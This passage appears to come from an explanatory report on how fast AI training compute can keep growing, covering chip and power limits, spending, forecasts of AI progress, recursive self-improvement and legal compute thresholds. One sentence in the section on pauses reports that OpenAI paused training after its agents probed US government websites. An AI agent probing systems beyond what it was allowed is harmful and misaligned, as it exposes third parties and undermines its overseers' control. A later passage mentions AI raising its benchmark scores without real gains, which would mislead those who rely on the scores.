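where D is the number of training tokens, B the tokens per batch, L the number of layers and t the minimum time per layer. Epoch AI assumed that D grows in proportion to the number of parameters and L as its cube root. A ninefold larger training budget, with three times the parameters and tokens, would then take at least 4.3 times as long. If communication within a server sets the pace, t is about 120 microseconds, and a nine-month run can reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers raises t to about 400 microseconds and lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰. Larger batches or faster networks would raise it again.

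These ceilings describe what is feasible, and some of the assumptions are generous. Using 80% of a company's AI capacity for one run would be a large change from 2024, when OpenAI's final training runs took less than 10% of its spending on R&D compute.

### Developments since the 2024 study

A year later, Owen (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, written for Epoch AI. He judged that limits on data, power and investment, and a shift towards algorithmic efficiency, all appeared surmountable. The think tank CNAS (2024) had also found that private companies could pay for large increases in compute without government help.

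Owen's colleagues Yafah Edelman and Jaime Sevilla were more cautious about the pace in Epoch AI's 2025 podcast *AI in 2040*. Edelman argued that growth had probably already fallen below 5× a year, but both still expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Reaching that from Grok 4 requires growth of only 2.6× a year, and reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires 3×.

Chip supply has grown faster than the 2024 study's projection required. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so a developer with a fifth of the world's supply could do it only once the total reached 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), triple the total a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

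Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the expected bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the limits on AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Supply still kept rising. Google's chip partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

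Power may become the tighter limit as a result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 GW, not counting cooling or other equipment. If sales grew 2.5× a year for two more years, the total would reach about 137 million. Even if each year's new chips were 1.34× as energy-efficient as the previous year's, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, all the chips would draw about 60 GW by the end of 2027. The 2024 study's central projection for AI data centres in the United States was 30 GW in 2030. Some of the chips will go to other countries, but either power supply has to grow much faster than utilities forecast in 2024 or chip sales have to slow.

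Individual sites have already reached the bottom of the range forecast for 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 GW in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion would need about 2.3 GW at Colossus 2's power use per unit of computing. Yet keeping up with growth of 5× a year would take several sites or one larger than Hyperion. If Meta used all of Hyperion for six months at 40% utilisation, a training run ending in mid-2028 would reach 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then.

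### When chip supply becomes the limit

New computing capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with about 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the largest training runs grow 5× a year while new capacity grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of the world's available computing must roughly double each year. A developer can achieve this by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, using more of its own chips for one run, or training for longer.

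The first option accounts for much of the difference so far. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year through 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that the two together had 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, so their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world total grows only 2.5× a year, they reach 80% in about three years, near the end of 2028.

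How much room is left inside each company can be estimated from OpenAI's chips. At the end of 2025, they could have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The 5× trend from Grok 4 gives a run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP at that date, or 5% of OpenAI's annual capacity. Suppose that a single run can use at most half of a company's chips for six months, which is 25% of annual capacity. The table shows when a run growing 5× a year would reach this limit, and when it would need every chip for a whole year:

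| Growth of the developer's capacity | Half the chips for six months | All the chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 3× a year | early 2029 | late 2031 |
| 4× a year | 2033 | 2039 |

The dates in the last row are unrealistically late, because a company growing at that rate would run short of other companies' chips first. Once a developer reaches its limit, its largest run can grow only as fast as its capacity. The calculation also assumes that runs have stayed on the 5× trend since Grok 4, which nobody outside the companies can confirm. If runs have grown more slowly, developers are further from their limits.

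Edelman thinks developers could keep up the 5× pace for at least a couple of years but probably won't choose to. xAI, for example, trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had 100,000 to 200,000. She adds that a slowdown would appear in published data perhaps a year late, because of the time between starting a training run and releasing the model.

### Why very long training runs do not pay

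Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that training runs will last a full year around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036) if they keep lengthening about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely. If run length stopped rising and everything else stayed the same, compute growth of 5× a year would slow to about 3.6× (5 / 1.4). Edelman estimates 2.5× to 3× because she thinks growth is already below 5×.

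A developer that starts early gets more training time but commits itself to older chips and methods. Suppose it wants to finish on a fixed date and cannot upgrade during the run. If the useful computing it can start with grows by a factor G each year, a run lasting T years is worth

T × G^(−T)

compared with one year of training on the computing available at the finish date. This is greatest when T = 1 / ln G. If chip capacity grows 2.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, G is 7.5 and the best length is about six months. If efficiency grows 10× a year, G is 25 and the best length is under four months. With fixed hardware and efficiency growth of 3×, it is 11 months.

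Developers can add chips and adopt some improvements during a run, so the best length may be longer than this simple model implies. But they also have commercial reasons to finish sooner, because each month of pre-training delays post-training and product development. Edelman considers three to six months reasonable. The 2024 study likewise projected that runs would stay under six months if hardware and algorithms kept improving at their current pace.

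### Spending and construction times

Cost does not rule out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. The larger run would use 400 times as much compute, which would cost $200 billion at the same prices. If price-performance keeps growing 1.35× to 1.49× a year, the run would cost $20 billion to $40 billion in late 2030. Buying the chips would cost much more, though the developer could reuse them.

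The leading companies already plan to spend on this scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

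Further growth at the same rate is harder to pay for. The cloud companies' spending has been rising about 70% a year, and chip capacity per dollar has been growing 1.49-fold a year. Together these match the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in new chip capacity. Once the top developers can no longer take chips from others, total spending must rise 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold a year for their capacity to grow 4-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029. One trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's economic output, and capital spending takes most of the cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

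Fast revenue growth is the best argument that investors might keep funding compute growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that demand for compute exceeded supply that spring despite record spending, and that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% during the year. A shortage encourages companies to build more data centres, but it also means that using chips for a large training run gives up more revenue from serving customers.

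Building takes time even when the money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps and wait for returns before each one. As projects become larger, each step takes longer:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
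| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of chips would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2× a year, as Epoch AI assumed, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain. Another passage in the essay gives eight months instead of a year and describes four months as plausible. The argument also concerns a company's total stock of chips, so training runs could still grow 5× a year for another year or two by using a larger share of it.

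Growth since then has not slowed in the way the essay describes. OpenAI plans to triple its spending in 2026, which is faster than 2.2×, and companies ordered more capacity before seeing the returns on earlier investments. Epoch AI's estimate of about two years to build a gigawatt data centre is at the short end of the range in the table. The essay quoted a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, then planned at over 1.5 GW, but under the newer estimate a larger capacity will be in place by January 2028. However, the slowest steps, building new chip factories and power lines, mainly affect expansion later in the decade.

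A forum commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts an earlier slowdown, with 2 GW training systems in 2028, when the trend from 2022 to 2026 would give 5 GW, and 5 GW systems between 2029 and 2031. Once each company has about 10 GW, split between training and serving users, the commenter expects pre-training compute to grow only about 1.35× to 1.5× a year, little faster than price-performance.

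### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also stop training by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

Pauses this short have little effect on a trend measured over years. If compute grows 5× a year, a two-week delay leaves it 6% lower than it would have been, and a three-month delay leaves it a third lower. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so the next run can be larger and make up some of the loss. By mid-November, Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI may have trained it before the September pause.

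If all the leading developers paused for one year between Grok 4's release and the end of 2030, and otherwise increased training compute 5× a year, average growth over the period would fall to 3.7× a year. A pause by one company matters less, since its rivals can still set the record for training compute.

### How large runs could be by the end of 2030

The end of 2030 comes five and a half years after Grok 4. By then, different growth rates would give these runs:

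| Growth from Grok 4 | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 3× a year | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 5× a year until mid-2028, then 2.5× | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 4× a year | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 5× a year | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |

Growth of 5× a year through 2030 is unlikely. The largest training run would then exceed 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the upper end of the 2024 study's estimate of what power supply would allow. Developers would also have to find more chips each year long after they had used most of the spare capacity in their own clusters. Growth of 4× a year is possible but would require a run close to the upper end of the study's range, or much faster construction of power plants than the study assumed.

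The rates of 2.5× and 3× require no such change in power supply, but they do depend on spending on chips rising for several more years. If spending levelled off after 2027, the stock of chips would still grow, and developers could still increase the share they use for training. Training runs would therefore keep getting larger for a time before their growth slowed towards the rate at which price-performance improves.

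## How forecasts and compute thresholds use the trends

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply growth in training compute by algorithmic progress to estimate growth in "effective compute", then use that to predict what models will be able to do. Plausible growth rates give estimates of effective compute that differ 300-fold after four years. Some laws set a training compute threshold above which developers have extra duties. Both uses assume that compute is a good guide to ability, and models released since 2024 have weakened that assumption.

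### From growth rates to ability

Take compute growth of 4× or 5× a year and algorithmic progress of 3× or 10× a year. Over four years compute grows 256-fold or 625-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 81-fold or 10,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute. To convert that into ability, a forecaster could use the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by k = 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They also related the scale to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that an AI agent completes half the time:

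time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted horizon of about three hours. Four years of growth from there would give:

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Gain in capability | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 21,000× | 1.67 | 1,400 hours |
| 5× | 3× | 51,000× | 1.82 | 2,500 hours |
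| 4× | 10× | 2.6 million× | 2.48 | 28,000 hours |
| 5× | 10× | 6.3 million× | 2.63 | 49,000 hours |

Most of the 300-fold spread in effective compute comes from algorithmic progress. The spread is much smaller on the capability scale, where the gains range from 1.6 to 2.5 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is large again in time horizons, which range from about eight months of full-time work to 25 years. The last column also extrapolates the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, whose horizons were a few hours at most.

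Past capability growth does little to narrow the range. The four combinations imply gains of 0.42 to 0.66 units a year. Ho and colleagues measured 0.55 units a year at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which excludes only the slowest combination. A forecaster should take k and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same study. Combining Ho and colleagues' k with algorithmic progress of 10× a year, instead of the 6× they estimated, would predict faster growth than they observed.

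### What well-known forecasts assumed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report estimating when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her method was to estimate how much compute such a system needs and how quickly developers are gaining access to compute. Cotra based the requirement on biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was around 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs by adulthood, and the highest was around 10⁴¹ FLOP, for the whole evolution of nervous systems. Epoch AI notes that she gave 10% weight to the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

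Her assumption about hardware has held up well. According to the summary *Draft report on AI timelines*, she expected compute per dollar to double every 2.5 years, or grow 1.32× a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.35×. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of 1.26× to 1.41× a year, and to reduce it by at most one to five OOMs in total. She chose a slower rate than the 1.7× a year that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers, because researchers were working directly on reducing the compute needed to train those. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress would pass five OOMs, her highest limit, in under 11 years.

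Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, her premises were impressively accurate but her conclusion was 20 years too late. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks underestimating algorithmic progress may have made her date more than a decade too late. Both judgements compare her date with newer forecasts, so they don't show when transformative AI will arrive.

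Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) builds on Cotra's approach and adds feedback from AI systems that can do some research tasks and so speed up further progress in software and hardware. His central assumption was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20% of those tasks (weighted by economic value) would need 10,000 times less. His central estimate for the time between the two levels was about three years. Without feedback, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in 3.7 years at 12× a year, or in 2.4 years at 50× a year.

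The forecast date for meeting Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP also depends on the growth rate. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, about 12.5 OOMs less. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 12× a year meets the requirement at the end of 2031, and 50× a year meets it in late 2027. If compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve at Cotra's rate, the date is 2037. At the two faster rates, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only 7 to 11 months.

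In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added up OOMs in the same way. He assumed about 0.5 OOM a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms, and this total of 1 OOM a year is below current estimates of 1.2 to 1.7. He separately counted gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length or use tools. His argument is weaker when it moves from effective compute to ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job. People's impressions of two models do not establish that equal increases in effective compute bring equal increases in useful ability.

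AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses a trend in time horizons to estimate when an AI system could do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. It assumes that such a system would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. Progress of 3× a year would then become 3⁵ ≈ 240× a year, and progress of 10× a year would become 100,000×. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. They have continued to revise their dates in 2026.

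### Extrapolating ability directly

Forecasters can avoid the conversion by extending a trend in capability directly. The Rosetta Stone method suits this because it places models on one capability scale without using their training compute or release dates. Ho and colleagues assumed growth of 0.55 units a year and projected a capability of 4.4 by October 2028, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

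The translation worked fairly well on existing models. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60% of the models with a measured time horizon and used the other 40% for validation. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The formula implies that horizons were doubling about every four months at the pace frontier models were improving, though the paper's main text gives five. METR's earlier figure, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months.

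Direct extrapolation avoids errors in estimates of compute and algorithmic progress, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue at the same pace. Ho and colleagues warn that their forecast does not account for the causes of growth, so it could miss a slowdown.

### What slower compute growth would do

A slowdown in compute growth would matter more if algorithmic progress slowed too. If compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year and algorithmic progress stays at 3×, growth in effective compute falls from 15× to 7.5× a year. Capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so it would rise about 26% more slowly. If algorithmic progress were 10× a year, capability would rise 18% more slowly.

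Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a larger effect because they assume that researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. In the long run

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

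where λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon grows at

s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. All these growth rates are logarithmic, so a fall from 5× to 2.5× a year lowers the rate by 43%, and the growth of time horizons falls by the same 43%.

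The conclusion depends on s staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but very little in method. On logarithmic scales, the horizons rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top. Part of the flattening may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data. Adjusting for this improved the fit, but two families are too few to establish whether s is constant.

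They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability they would reach it seven years later than the trend implies. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, even a one-week horizon would come seven years behind the trend instead of two. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still slow horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

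These delays depend on when the slowdown begins, because milestones reached before then are not delayed. Whitfill and colleagues used METR's seven-month doubling time for horizons. If horizons instead double every four months from GPT-5's predicted three hours, they reach a month of full-time work in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot find better algorithms without more compute, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

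### Ability has risen without record training runs

On Epoch AI's dashboard, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over the same period, only Grok 3 and then Grok 4, in July 2025, set new records for known training compute.

These rates can be compared with growth in compute by converting between the two capability scales. If 0.55 units on the Rosetta Stone scale and 14 ECI points both represent a year of frontier progress, one unit equals about 25 points. With the slope k = 0.168, compute growth of 5× a year would then add about 7 points a year. That is more than the entire rise among non-reasoning models, which would mean better algorithms and data contributed nothing. Compute for non-reasoning models probably grew more slowly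 than 5× a year because developers shifted effort to reasoning training, but the slope could also be too high.

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months earlier and very likely trained with more compute. A forecast based on training compute would have predicted a decline. At k = 0.168, achieving the gain through compute alone would have required a 28-fold increase.

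The procedure can account for this result by counting the whole gain as algorithmic progress, including here the benefit of longer answers. But if a forecaster calculates algorithmic progress as whatever compute does not explain, the procedure will fit any history. It can be tested only when the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from other models or from experiments. Ho thinks better data explains the recent rise in capability better than scale-dependent innovations do, because those innovations require more training compute to produce their gains.

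### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying compute by algorithmic progress also goes wrong when the gain from better algorithms depends on compute. An appendix by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares two simple formulas. In the usual one, effective compute is algorithmic quality A times training compute T. In the other it is

min(A, T) × T

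so better algorithms help only up to the point where there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose the second formula is true, good algorithms are plentiful, and compute grows 5× a year. Effective compute is then T², which grows 25× a year. An analyst who uses the first formula divides out the compute and concludes that algorithms are improving 5× a year on their own, when that improvement actually depends on larger runs. The error doesn't affect forecasts while compute keeps growing 5× a year. If compute growth falls to 2×, the analyst will predict that effective compute grows 10× a year, but the true rate will be 4×. If compute stops growing, the analyst will still predict 5×, but effective compute will stop growing too.

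The second formula is deliberately extreme, and real algorithms probably fall between the two. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

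### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

If AI systems take over AI research, better algorithms could make them better researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the research effort available each year. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long, and progress speeds up without limit. If r = 0.5, each takes twice as long, and progress keeps slowing.

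Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. Ho notes that some of them assume algorithmic progress of 3× a year. His best guess is 10×, which would roughly double those estimates because r is the ratio of two logarithmic growth rates. But the estimates also count gains from training larger models as the work of researchers, which makes r look too high. Given both errors, Ho now considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did before, though still possible. He gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in one year, roughly the pace in AI 2027's faster case above.

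Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3× a year. They estimate how capability responds to effective compute from a regression across models, in which the ECI rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition then holds if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

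The only direct evidence on productivity is poor. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than that model. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and coding is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

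Their conclusion is sensitive to the other two numbers. The next table recalculates the product with algorithmic progress of 10× a year, and with the slope of about 4.3 ECI points that k = 0.168 implies:

| Algorithmic progress | Product with a slope of 6.5 | Product with a slope of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 10× a year | 1.18 | 0.78 |

One of the four combinations passes the threshold. If the true productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, all the values would halve and none would pass. An average over 16 points could also understate the current effect. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have raised productivity by about 19%, enough to meet the condition even with the original numbers.

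Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more to research. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that programmers working on OpenAI's Codex merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

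Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating as AI becomes more useful. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, since people observe that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. METR's test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this comparison. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

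Some parts of AI development may also improve much faster than others. If two processes each take half of the compute for a training run, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the run still needs half as much compute as before. Agents are likely to do best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as making code run faster, and less well at choosing new designs. Progress could therefore come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could become much better at improving its own benchmark scores without becoming much better at most economically useful work.

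Compute could limit automated research too. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an Epoch AI report in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers would have trouble dividing their work and recombining the results. Improvements in data may be less restricted, because AI systems could help build tasks for reinforcement learning, but nobody knows how much that would help.

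METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not settle the dispute, because progress can be this fast whether or not each improvement leads to larger ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for this effect, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles if the number is above 1, but the effect dies out if it is below 1, however fast progress is at the time. The number could also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

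Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In a note on METR's website (2026), two of the paper's authors write that the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of their model. They don't find any of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

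### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators base thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

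Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly others will follow. It calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, price-performance and training time. It then assumes that the compute of the year's other notable models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010, and counts the models above each threshold.

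| Start of year | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP (median projection) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | more than 200 |

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6× a year, the number of notable models published grows 18% a year, and the most expensive training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off at $30 billion, gives 61 models above the threshold by 2030, and an aggressive one, with a $1 trillion cluster, gives 528. Even the conservative count is many times today's, because ordinary models start to cross a threshold once the largest runs are well past it.

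The first of these projections may have been too high. Estimates based on Epoch AI's data put four models released by the end of 2025 above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. The true number may well be larger, because developers disclosed nothing about the compute of several other leading models.

The number of models a regulator must oversee also depends on how the law defines a model. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions based on the same original training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count once. A law that covers each version separately would apply to more models.

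### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a higher level of ability. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year, and at 60× the same tenfold drop takes under seven months.

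A regulator who wants to keep covering the same number of leading models has to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. One who wants to keep covering the same abilities has to lower it. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold four years later would be:

| Aim | Threshold after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Cover only the largest runs, which grow 5× a year | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Cover the same ability, with algorithmic progress of 3× a year | 1 × 10²⁴ |
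| Cover the same ability, with algorithmic progress of 10× a year | 1 × 10²² |

No single threshold can track both the frontier and a fixed level of ability for long. A threshold that rises with frontier compute exempts models as capable as those it once covered. If it instead falls as algorithms improve, to keep covering the same level of ability, it soon includes training runs that many companies and universities could afford. The lower figures may exaggerate the problem, because some innovations save less compute in small runs. Small models are also often efficient because they were distilled from a larger model, which would itself have exceeded the threshold.

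Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, which affects its ability. A threshold is therefore more useful to regulators as a first filter for choosing which models to test than as a measure of danger.

The erosion matters more for proposals to ban large training runs. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. Algorithmic progress would force governments to lower the limit repeatedly, and eventually a dangerous model might need so few chips that inspectors could not find them. Developers could also spread a large run across many small sites. Barnett argues that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research on algorithms too. He expects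 those restrictions to be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.
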